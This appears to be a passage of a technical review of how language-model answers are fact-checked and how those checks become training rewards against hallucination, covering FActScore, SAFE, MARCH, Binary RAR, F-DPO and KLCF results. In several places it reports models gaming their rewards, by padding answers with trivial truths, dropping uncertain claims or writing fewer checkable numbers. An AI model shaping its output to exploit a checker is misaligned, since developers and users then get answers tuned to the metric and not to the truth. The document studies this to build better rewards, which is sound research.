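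A checker can avoid confusing the subject with namesakes by searching only the subject's own article, but then it misses facts recorded elsewhere. Human annotators miss such facts too. Min and colleagues' annotators marked as unsupported a claim that the writer Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which was confirmed in Wikipedia's article on the newspaper but not mentioned in its article on Arbore.

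Other claims can only be refuted by an absence of evidence. Articles don't list the films an actor did not appear in, so the annotators rejected a claim that an actor appeared in a film if neither the actor's page nor the film's page mentioned the other. That is reasonable for a star with a complete filmography, but much less so for someone whose whole article is two paragraphs long.

Evidence can also be out of date. Saving web pages before training makes checking faster, but a model that correctly names a new government minister will then contradict a page saved last year. Live search avoids this, although it can return different evidence for the same claim on different days.

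The choice of source affects rejections more than acceptances. *FactAlign* (2024) reran SAFE with Wikipedia in place of Google. The two versions' counts of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93, but their counts of unsupported claims had a correlation of 0.82. The paper treats the change as minor, which may be right for comparing models. The change matters more for training, because the hallucination penalty falls on the claims that the checker rejects.

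### Combining the verdicts

FActScore is the share of an answer's claims that the source supports, averaged over a model's answers. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind it: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. If all claims matter equally, Keller's nationality counts as much as her prize. The average also leaves out questions the model declines to answer, so a model can raise its score by answering fewer questions.

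SAFE addresses this with a measure called F1@K, where K is the number of facts a reader would want. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of claims that are supported, and recall, the number of supported claims divided by K and capped at 1. With K set at 64, the Keller answer has a precision of 0.57 and a recall of 4/64, or 0.06, so its F1@64 is 0.11. Among the 2024 models that *HalluLens* (2025) reports on, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, at 92.8%, but its F1@64 was 73.5 because it stated fewer facts. GPT-4 Turbo's F1@64 was 95.0.

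An average can be accurate even when many verdicts are wrong, as the Keller table shows. Min and colleagues report that their automatic score came within 2 percentage points of the human one, but both scores are averages over sets of biographies. Their ChatGPT-based checker was the best at judging single claims, yet it overestimated the accuracy of biographies by InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, by 5.1 points, because it mostly erred by accepting claims it should have rejected. A checker built on a small Llama model made more mistakes on single claims, but its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections largely cancelled out, so its estimate was off by only 1.4 points.

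The second checker is adequate for ranking models, because its errors cancel out over 500 biographies. But training compares answers to the same question, and in many of these comparisons the checker's errors cause the wrong answer to be rewarded. A developer choosing a checker for training therefore needs to know a and b for single claims.

### Cheaper designs and their errors

Checking claim by claim takes a lot of computation because the judge has to read new passages for every claim. The original VeriScore also works through an answer one sentence at a time. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sped this up by sending all the sentences to the splitting model at once, running the web searches in parallel and then judging all the claims together. This shortens the wait, but the judge still reads as much text as before.

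Other designs reduce the work itself or change what the judge sees. One is MARCH, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, in which the checker never sees the answer it is checking. The table compares the designs on the Keller answer:

| Design | Model calls | What it needs | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim by claim | 7, plus 1 or 2 for splitting | Passages for each claim | Rejects true claims when it finds no evidence |
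| One contradiction check | 1 | Passages for the whole answer | Accepts false claims that no document mentions |
| Judge without evidence | 1 | Nothing | Accepts plausible false claims |
| Judge with a reference answer | 1 | A stored correct answer | Rejects correct answers that the reference leaves out |
| MARCH | 1 to write questions, several to answer them | Source documents | Leaves claims without numbers unchecked |

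*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses the contradiction check. The system retrieves eight passages for the whole answer and asks a judge, in a single call, whether anything in the answer conflicts with them. The judge's yes or no is the reward. The method processes two to four times as many answers as VeriScore on the same hardware.

The obituary contradicts the year of death in the Keller answer, so the judge would rightly reject the whole answer. If the policy then corrected the year but kept the false claim about the prize, the answer would probably pass, because no document about the chemist mentions the prize. Her birthplace, which is correct but also undocumented, would pass too. A contradiction check accepts every undocumented claim, whereas a claim-by-claim check rejects it.

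The two designs differ more when there is less evidence. With no documents, one accepts every claim and the other rejects every claim. Chen, Asai and colleagues discarded any training question with fewer than three usable web pages, so we can learn little from their training about how the method would work on a subject with almost no coverage.

Judging claims without evidence saves the work of retrieving it, but the verdicts are often useless. When Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether claims from its own biographies were true, without showing it any passages, it accepted 90% of them, although annotators had found only 58% supported. It must therefore have accepted at least about three quarters of the unsupported claims. Its F1 score for finding unsupported claims, which combines precision and recall, was 25, compared with 58 for a rule that marks every claim as unsupported. With Wikipedia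 passages, ChatGPT scored 80.

ChatGPT in 2023 knew much less than today's models, so a current judge would recognize more of those false claims, but the model being trained improves too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge worked without reference answers, and the share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them got stronger. The judge also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

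General quality judges may also give little weight to factual accuracy. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe one that scored answers from 0 to 10. When they corrected the factual error in an answer and changed nothing else, its score rose by 0.1.

A stored reference answer makes judging much easier, because the judge only has to decide whether two short answers mean the same thing. Simple programs do this poorly outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite rule-based checkers that recognized only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. A language model handles differences in wording better, but it is still limited by any gaps in the reference. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 16.4% of the answers that researchers had collected as wrong were correct but had been misjudged because the references were incomplete or the comparison failed. A reference helps less with long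 answers. For example, a reference biography of Keller that left out the prize wouldn't settle whether she won it.

### Hiding the answer from the checker

A judge that sees a claim while reading the evidence may look for reasons to accept it. Li and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, call this confirmation bias and designed MARCH to prevent it. One model plays three roles, with different instructions for each:

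1. The solver answers a question using a set of documents.
2. The proposer turns each important number in the answer into a question. For the Keller answer, it would ask in what year she won the prize and in what year she died.
3. The checker answers those questions from the documents alone. It sees neither the original answer nor the numbers the proposer took from it, and it can reply that the documents don't say.

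The checker answers several times, and its most common reply is used. A program then compares the numbers. If any differ, the whole answer gets a reward of −1; otherwise it gets 0. Training uses no human labels and updates the model on both the solver's answer and the checker's replies.

FACTS Grounding tests whether an answer is fully supported by a long document. Training Llama-3.1-8B with MARCH on biomedical questions raised its score on this benchmark from 57.1% to 85.2%, while training on general questions raised it to 80.1%. With either set of questions, the model's average over two other hallucination benchmarks rose from 55.2% to about 75%.

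These gains are probably somewhat too high, because Li and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version with the best average on the benchmarks they used for evaluation. They also took a majority verdict over eight answers to each question but copied most other models' scores from published results, so the comparison with larger commercial models is less reliable than the comparison with Llama before training.

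It is also unclear how much the blinding contributes, because none of the ablations (experiments that change one part of the system at a time) compares a blind checker with one that can see the answer. They vary the reward, the starting model and whether the checker's replies are part of training. Training on the checker's replies as well as the solver's raised the average over seven tests from 59.0% to 61.3% with general questions, but this doesn't measure the effect of blinding.

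Restricting the check to numbers avoids a problem that Min and colleagues ran into in 2023. They tried having a model answer a question about each claim and comparing its answer with the one in the claim, instead of asking whether the claim was true. On InstructGPT's biographies, the F1 score dropped from 79 to 65. For the claim that Samuel Oboh is an architect, the generated question was what his job was, and the model answered "Vice President". Both answers were correct, but they didn't match, so the checker rejected a true claim. Years and quantities rarely have two correct values. However, MARCH would never check Keller's nationality, birthplace or profession.

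Blinding also can't remove errors that the solver and the checker share, since they are the same model. If the model misreads a table when writing the answer, it may misread the table the same way when checking. In that respect MARCH resembles a self-consistency check whose samples have to come from documents.

The number of questions per answer also fell during training, because an answer with fewer checkable numbers has fewer chances to fail. Telling the proposer to write at least three questions largely stopped the decline.

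### How often judges misjudge factual claims

The error rates given earlier for an LLM verifier come from mathematics and don't carry over to factual claims, or even to other maths checkers. Gupta and Joshi also cite a maths checker that accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct ones.

For factual claims, Seo and colleagues provide some of the best evidence. They gave 13 judges a document and a statement and asked whether the document supported it. The examples covered news, medicine, law and everyday conversation. Before comparing the judges, they looked for mistakes in the human labels. They found 344 examples out of 1,749 where a strong model disagreed with the label and gave a convincing explanation, and checked them by hand:

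| Result of the manual check | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| The statement was ambiguous | 159 |
| The human label was wrong | 117 |
| The model was wrong | 68 |

The model was at fault in only one case in five. More corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported" than the reverse, so the original annotators had been too strict more often than too lenient. Judging one ambiguous statement required knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. For others, the answer depended on whether "1,000" is an acceptable way to report 1,000.3.

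Cleaning the data raised every judge's score and changed their ranking. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements. The judges' prompts contained instructions but no worked examples.

| Judge | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 | 78.1 |
| MiniCheck 7B, a small specialized checker | 73.4 | 81.2 |
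| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 |

Adding nine worked examples to the prompt helped 11 of the 12 general models, and o1 then came first. MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth after the cleaning, but it remains attractive for training because it is small and takes little compute to run. It trailed o1 most on statements that required combining several pieces of information.

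If the errors are evenly split, a score of 86 corresponds to an a and a b of roughly 14% each, and a J of about 0.72. These are early 2025 models, and the strongest current judges probably do better. But the test covers only the ruling step. Each judge received the relevant document and a statement that made sense on its own, so it couldn't fail by retrieving a document about the wrong Anna Keller.

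Missing evidence lowers J further. Suppose a judge has a J of 0.72 when it has evidence, but the search finds nothing for 20% of claims, true and false alike. If the checker rejects those claims, b rises to 31% and a falls to 11%. If it accepts them, a rises to 31% and b falls to 11%. Either way J drops to 0.58, because a claim with no evidence gets the same verdict whether it is true or false. Rejecting is better only if the search finds nothing more often for false claims than for true ones. That is likely for famous people, whose real prizes are usually mentioned somewhere online, and less likely for obscure people.

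Disagreement between human annotators limits how precisely anyone can measure these rates. Two annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims in the biographies that Min and colleagues studied. Seo and colleagues' annotators spent about four minutes on each of the 344 examples whose labels a model had disputed, and initially agreed only 52% of the time. Because people reviewed only these examples, a wrong label that all four screening models agreed with would have stayed in the data and counted as correct.

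A good score on one benchmark also doesn't guarantee a good score on another. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained judges that quote the evidence for each part of a claim and name the type of error, which makes their verdicts easier for a person to audit. They then retrained a 7-billion-parameter judge on examples aimed at its weaknesses. After the last round of retraining, its score had risen by 15 points on one hallucination benchmark and fallen by 12 on another that tests common misconceptions. More varied data might have prevented the drop, but it is a reason not to assume that a judge's published error rates apply to a new policy's answers.

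### Errors that the judge and the policy share

An error rate measured on one set of answers can also be misleading if the judge is especially lenient toward the policy. This leniency can come from self-preference, which is a judge's tendency to rate its own writing, or writing by a similar model, above equally good writing by others. It can also come from a shared misconception, which is a false belief that both models picked up from similar training data.

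Splitting an answer into claims should reduce self-preference, since it removes most of the style that a judge could recognize. It doesn't help when the judge and the model that wrote the answer share a misconception. If both have wrongly learned that Keller won the prize, the claim looks just as plausible to the judge after rewriting.

The 2023 biographies show how hard it is to distinguish self-preference from other causes of error. Judging without evidence, ChatGPT overestimated the accuracy of its own biographies by 32 points, which looks like self-preference, but it overestimated the accuracy of InstructGPT's by 40. The two models came from the same company and may have shared many false beliefs, or ChatGPT may have accepted most claims that sounded plausible.

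Evidence helps only if the judge uses it. In another case from Min and colleagues, a small Llama judge accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, both without evidence and with retrieved passages, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect. The researchers blame a strong association between the name and the nationality. A policy trained on similar text would probably make the same guess, and this judge would reward it.

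Research groups that train against a judge often use a different one for the final evaluation. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen models against a larger Qwen judge but evaluated them with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. For short questions, they defined the hallucination rate as OpenAI does, as the share of all questions answered incorrectly, so a model can lower its rate by saying "I don't know". At Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained with their fast version of VeriScore and evaluated with the original. They consider this partial evidence that the policy hadn't just adapted to one judge, but the evidence is weak because both versions split answers and search the web in much the same way. Li and colleagues graded their Llama models with a large Qwen model, which guards against self-preference, but they also used that judge for a Qwen policy.

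Another common remedy is to let several judges vote. If their errors were independent, a majority of nine would be far more accurate than any one of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one short text implies another, contradicts it or does neither, a task called natural-language inference. This is much like checking a claim against a passage, but involves no searching. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people.

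Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors coincide with a correlation, φ, which is 0 if two judges err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. The average over all pairs was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, so even an unlimited number of such judges would provide only about 2.6 independent votes. On two other inference datasets, the nine judges provided the equivalent of 2.4 and 2.5 independent votes. The same measure for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8.

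The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On the other two datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or using an established statistical method for combining annotators' labels, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected from independent judges.

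Even when all nine judges gave the same verdict, they were wrong 9% of the time. Training only on unanimous verdicts would therefore still reward some false claims, specifically ones that models from many companies label as true.

Some of these shared errors may be disagreements about how to read a sentence. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people were divided, and a model that reads more literally than the majority would be marked wrong. On the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, about half of the wrong verdicts were "contradiction" where most people saw none. If judges do the same with longer documents, a contradiction check would reject some true answers, and a second judge from another company would often make the same mistake.

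## Turning verdicts into penalties for false statements

An oracle's verdicts change a model only once a developer builds them into a training objective. The developer has to choose which answers to train on, how heavily to penalize one false claim in a long answer, and how to score "I don't know". These choices strongly affect the results. With verdicts from the same kind of checker, one training method barely reduced a model's share of false claims, while another cut it by a third.

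### Filtering, preference pairs and online rewards

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a prompt x, and the oracle scores each answer by the share of its claims that it accepts. The simplest method is to filter. The developer keeps only the best-scoring answer, y*, and trains the model to reproduce it by minimizing

loss = −log π(y*|x)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y. This formula contains no penalty for false statements. If the best of the eight answers has nine true claims and one false one, training makes all ten more likely.

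Preference pairs add a rejected answer. With y⁺ as the preferred answer, y⁻ as the rejected one and π₀ as the frozen starting model, DPO uses

m = log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)]

loss = −log σ(βm)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training increases the margin m, and a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

Online training scores new answers as the policy writes them. It maximizes the average of

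r(x, y) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where r is the reward and the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. GRPO is a common way to do this.

Chen, Asai and colleagues tried all three on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, using VeriScore's claim-by-claim method to score the training answers. On average across two tests of long answers, 61.9% of the original model's claims were false or unsupported. Filtering lowered this to 60.9%, preference pairs to 53.4%, and an online reward to 40.6%. For the pairs, they chose the two answers with the largest gap in score, provided their lengths differed by less than 10%, so that the model wouldn't simply learn to write less.

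They blame the weak results of the first two methods on fixed data. The starting model wrote all the training answers, so even the preferred ones contain its errors, and the data doesn't change as the model changes.

### Correcting preference pairs that favor false answers

Many developers already have preference data collected for general quality. This data can reward false statements, because people and judge models often prefer a fluent, confident answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* gives the example of an annotator who prefers an elaborate answer naming Sydney as Australia's capital to the single word "Canberra".

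The paper's method, F-DPO, labels each answer as factual or hallucinated and makes two changes to DPO. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, it swaps them. Then, for every pair with one factual and one hallucinated answer, it subtracts a constant c from the margin:

loss = −log σ(β(m − c))

The weight on each pair's gradient is proportional to 1 − σ(β(m − c)). In ordinary DPO, c is 0, so this factor starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin m grows. With β at 0.1, for example, it falls to 0.12 when m reaches 20. The paper sets c to 100, which keeps the factor close to 1 at that margin. The constant therefore at most doubles the initial weight, and its larger effect is to keep the weight from shrinking. This also explains why the researchers saw little benefit from raising c above 100.

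Seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters were trained on 45,000 pairs, some of which contained correct answers that a language model had deliberately corrupted. Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO lowered it in six, most of all in Qwen3-8B, where it fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. In Gemma-2-2B, it rose from 9.8% to 11.6%. The rate for Qwen2.5-14B was 8.0% with ordinary DPO, 3.6% with swapping alone, 3.2% with the constant alone, and 0.8% with both.

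The oracle was GPT-4o-mini, which did not search for evidence. The same model also graded the results, and the hallucination rate is the share of answers it scored below 5 out of 10. The paper reports a correlation of 0.8 between the model's scores and human ratings on a sample. This is reassuring about ordinary answers but doesn't rule out shared misconceptions.

TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with stored answers, is a better check. F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on its multiple-choice questions from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. The improvement is real, but wrong answers fell by about a sixth on this test, compared with nearly nine-tenths as measured by GPT-4o-mini. TruthfulQA is deliberately hard, which may account for part of the difference.

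### Partial credit or all-or-nothing

An online reward can give partial credit for a mostly accurate answer. If an answer has n claims and the oracle accepts T of them, the graded reward is

r = T/n

The contradiction check that Chen, Asai and colleagues use gives the binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) instead:

r = 1 if the judge finds no contradiction, and 0 otherwise

In the earlier GRPO example, four biographies were 70% to 100% correct, and the graded reward favored both the perfect one and the 90% one. If the judge catches every error, the binary reward gives +0.75 to the perfect biography and −0.25 to each of the others, so the one with one mistake is penalized as much as the one with three. If all four contain a mistake, the group provides no training signal.

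The rewards also differ in which claims they encourage a model to include. Suppose the oracle is perfect and the model is considering one more claim, which is true with probability p. The table adds a third option, which subtracts λ points for each of the F false claims:

| Reward | Adding the claim raises the expected reward if |
| --- | --- |
| Graded: T/n | p is higher than the share of claims already correct |
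| Binary: 1 only if nothing is false | Never |
| Points: T − λF | p is higher than λ/(1 + λ) |

With the graded reward, a model can raise its score by padding an answer with obvious truths or by dropping its less certain claims. Each claim it drops raises the average, which makes the next-weakest claim worth dropping too. Under the binary reward, padding doesn't help, but each uncertain claim lowers the chance of earning the reward. Ten claims that are each 95% likely to be true have a 60% chance of all being true, while five such claims have a 77% chance. Shorter answers are therefore safer, and only the KL term stops the model from writing very little.

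Chen, Asai and colleagues found that models trained on the graded reward wrote vaguer answers or added true but irrelevant statements. In one of their ablations, a model trained with the binary reward and a KL weight of 0.001 wrote short, uninformative answers, and raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* addresses these problems by adding terms for detail and relevance to the reward.

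### When "I don't know" should earn more than a guess

The points reward has a fixed threshold, and the same rule works for a single question. Give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right expects

p − λ(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above 0, the score for abstaining, when p(1 + λ) > λ. Answering therefore pays when p exceeds

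t = λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 3, a wrong answer subtracts as much from the score as three correct answers add, and the threshold t is 0.75. The threshold is 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.9 for λ = 9. With λ = 0, which is ordinary accuracy, the threshold is 0 and any guess is worth making.

GRPO applies this threshold through the group average. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, with five correct answers, two wrong ones and one "I don't know". At λ = 3 the average is (5 − 6)/8, or −0.125, so "I don't know" scores above average and becomes more likely. At λ = 1 the average is +0.375, so "I don't know" becomes less likely. The model was right in five of its seven attempts, or 71%, which is between the thresholds of 50% (λ = 1) and 75% (λ = 3). If none of the eight samples had been an abstention, GRPO would have had none to reinforce, so a model that never abstains can't learn to do so this way.

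Binary RAR gives 1 for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" (which contains nothing to contradict) and 0 for a wrong answer. For any three rewards, the threshold is

t = (r_abstain − r_wrong)/(r_correct − r_wrong)

which is 1 in this case. Abstaining is always at least as good as answering, and the model has to be certain before an answer is equally good.

### The argument that ordinary grading rewards guessing

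Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute much of the hallucination that remains after training to the λ = 0 case. They compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so guessing scores better on average than leaving the question blank. They prove that under such grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

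"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but its instructions may still score "I don't know" below a decent answer that contains a hallucination. Developers compete on these scores, so the paper argues that adding a few hallucination tests won't change the incentive to guess.

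They propose adding a penalty for mistakes to existing benchmarks and stating it in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the formula above solved for λ. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Stating the penalty lets one model do well at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. Otherwise, a model that answers less often scores best at some thresholds and one that answers more often scores best at others. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeat the argument in the *Nature* paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and call such tests "open rubric" evaluations.

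The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the remedy has met several objections. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) argues that teaching a model to say "I don't know" hides gaps in its knowledge without filling them, and can make the model lazy. It proposes teaching the missing facts instead. In its account, common facts crowd out rare ones during pretraining, so the model gives a popular answer whatever the question is about. For each fact in a database, the method finds the model's most probable wrong answers, and uses DPO and ordinary training on the correct answer to make that answer more likely. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on PopQA, a set of short questions about people and things of varying fame, from 16.3% to 48.6%.

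That is a large gain, and it reduces the need for abstention, but the model still can't answer half the questions and has to either guess or abstain on those. The method also needs a stored correct answer for every fact, which low-resource domains lack.

Kalai and colleagues argue that web search does not make abstention unnecessary, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. It concludes that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. This is true in principle, since a model that always abstains never hallucinates, but a useful model has to abstain selectively.

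The most serious difficulty is that the model still has to estimate p. A penalty only makes abstaining the better choice when p is below the threshold. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that three categories are too few. A slightly wrong date and a dangerous dose both count as wrong, and a long biography counts as an error if it contains a single falsehood. Rewarding stated confidence avoids choosing one threshold in advance, but oracle errors affect those rewards as well as shifting the abstention threshold.

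### Binary RAR in practice

Experiments with Binary RAR give some evidence on whether changing the reward affects how often models guess. Chen, Asai and colleagues took prompts that real users had sent to chatbots and kept those that called for factual answers. For each prompt, they ran a web search based on a reference response and saved up to ten pages. During training, the system searched only these pages, and Qwen3-32B was the judge.

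They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using eight answers per prompt and typically 2,000 steps. The table below shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The first three columns of numbers are hallucination rates in percent (lower is better), and the last two measure general quality (higher is better).

| Online reward for Qwen3-8B | Biographies | Both long-answer tests | Short answers | AlpacaEval | Ten general tests |
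| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 76.2 | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| General quality judge | 80.4 | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Graded VeriScore | 51.7 | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8 | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

On long answers, the original model's hallucination rate was 76.2% for biographies and 47.6% for WildHallucinations, a broader set of topics. The paper quotes two starting rates, the 76.2% for biographies and the 61.9% average across both sets. Binary RAR cut both of these starting rates by about 40%.

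Binary RAR and the graded factual reward perform similarly on long answers. They differ much more on short answers and on AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares the overall quality of responses. The graded reward lowered the model's AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, and Binary RAR lowered it by 0.8. On Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR reduced the hallucination rate from 66.2% to 37.7% on long answers and from 68.7% to 41.9% on short answers. The graded reward reduced these rates to 46.9% and 62.2%.

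The trained 8B model wrote much shorter biographies. The number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore removed mostly false claims, which required some ability to tell which claims were doubtful.

On short questions, the improvement came from abstaining. The evaluation told the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and the reported figures imply these shares:

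| Qwen3-8B | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PopQA, before | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA, after | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA, before | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA, after | 44% | 28% | 28% |

The abstract's "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" are drops in percentage points. The number of wrong answers fell by 62% and 43%.

On PopQA, training reduced the model's correct answers by 2.4 points and its wrong answers by 44.4 points. That is a good trade if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a twentieth of the reward for a correct one. When the researchers told the model to guess anyway, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training hadn't erased the answers.

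The model still guesses too often by most standards. Only 40% of its remaining attempts on PopQA are right. At λ = 1 it would score −8.8 points per hundred questions, while a model that always abstained would score 0. Although the reward has a threshold of 1, the model didn't abstain more, partly because of the KL term. In theory, the best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales. Correct answers and abstentions have the same reward, so they keep their original proportions relative to each other, and only wrong answers become rarer. On new questions, though, the model has to predict which answers are wrong, and it does so imperfectly.

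The grading was fairly independent of the training judge. The evaluation compared short answers with stored ones, using GPT-4.1 to match wording on PopQA. For long answers, GPT-4.1 models checked each claim and counted unsupported ones as hallucinations, whereas the training judge had penalized only contradictions. This should favor the model trained on VeriScore, so Binary RAR's small lead on long answers is more convincing than its size suggests.

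The general-quality results need more caution. The researchers stopped a run if any general test fell by more than 10%, so they used some of the same tests to choose the model and to evaluate it. They stopped the graded-reward run at 1,000 steps for this reason. The comparison is therefore between two tuned systems and doesn't isolate the effect of a binary reward. In an ablation, turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a cut-off of 0.5 still harmed general quality, so judging the answer as a whole seems to matter as well as the absence of partial credit.

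### A reward without searches during training

Neither online reward gives a model credit for a fact that it knows and leaves out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, add such credit with a method called KLCF, which also moves all the searching to before training. It prepares two things in advance:

1. The starting model answers each prompt eight times, and another model splits the answers into claims.
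2. A judge checks every claim against a copy of Wikipedia and labels it as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.
3. The supported claims, without duplicates and trivia, become a checklist for that prompt.
4. The supported and refuted claims become training data for a small model that scores the truth of a claim without evidence.

During training, a checker compares each new answer with the checklist and counts the items that the answer states correctly (C), contradicts (X) or omits (O). The factual part of the reward is

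r = κ · C/(C + X + O) + γ · C/(C + X) + μ · (average truth score of the answer's claims)

where κ, γ and μ add up to 1. Smaller terms cover style, format and length. Suppose a biography of the chemist states six of ten checklist facts correctly, contradicts two and omits two. Its recall is 0.6 and its precision 0.75. Deleting the two contradictions would raise precision to 1 and leave recall at 0.6, so the model would have to add the missing facts to score higher. The truth score covers claims that aren't on the checklist.

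These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B, trained directly from its pretrained version:

| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.8% | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| FActScore | 54.8% | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Truth score only | 69.6% | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| KLCF (weights ¼, ¼, ½) | 61.2% | 0.68 | 0.55 |

The truth score alone produced the most accurate model by far, but that model left out much of the correct information it could have given. The checklist alone barely improved accuracy. Using both raised precision without lowering recall. The combination needed 20 hours of preparation, then took about 2 seconds per answer when the checks ran in parallel, compared with about 11 for FActScore.

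Although Li, Wang and colleagues describe the reward as retrieval-free, its labels come from an LLM judge with Wikipedia evidence. The main benchmarks also check claims against retrieved text, so the same kind of judge supplied the labels and graded the results. The preparation step discards claims for which Wikipedia has too little information, so for a subject that Wikipedia barely covers, the checklist would be nearly empty and the truth model would have few examples to learn from. The checklist contains only facts that the starting model produced at least once in eight attempts, so the method can't teach it new ones.

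### Deleting doubtful claims, and a retest of the online rewards

Filtering has the drawback that even the best answer contains false claims. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, fix this by editing the answer before training on it. Their method, calibration-aware generation, works on models that reason before answering:

1. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the model's reasoning.
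2. A step is labelled reliable if the share of supported claims reaches a cut-off, and unreliable otherwise.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the final answer to remove or soften anything that depends on an unreliable step.
4. The model trains on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer, so that it learns to label its own steps and leave out the doubtful ones.

In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the average VeriScore factuality from 67.8% to 79.8%. Luo and colleagues justify the cut-off with the same calculation as the abstention threshold. If a true statement earns a reward of u₁ and a false one a penalty of u₂, the model should include a statement when its probability of being true is at least u₂/(u₁ + u₂). Cut-offs of 0.4 to 0.5 worked best in their tests. A cut-off of 0.4 corresponds to λ = 0.67, so the penalty for a false statement is smaller than the reward for a true one. That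 is lenient for a method meant to reduce hallucination, but they chose the cut-off to maximize a score that also rises with the number of correct claims.

They compared the method with both online rewards on five models. The graded reward in this comparison included the extra terms for detail and relevance. The table gives the percentage of claims that VeriScore found supported, averaged over five benchmarks:

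| Model | Original | Graded VeriScore | Binary RAR | Calibration-aware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 70.4 |

The online rewards hardly changed accuracy on any model. On Llama-3.1-8B, they raised the combined VeriScore, which balances accuracy against the number of correct claims, from 61.5 to about 68. The score rose because the model wrote more correct claims, which increased recall from 68% to about 81%, but the share of false claims stayed the same. Calibration-aware generation improved accuracy by 7.5 to 10.6 points but somewhat reduced recall on the Qwen models.

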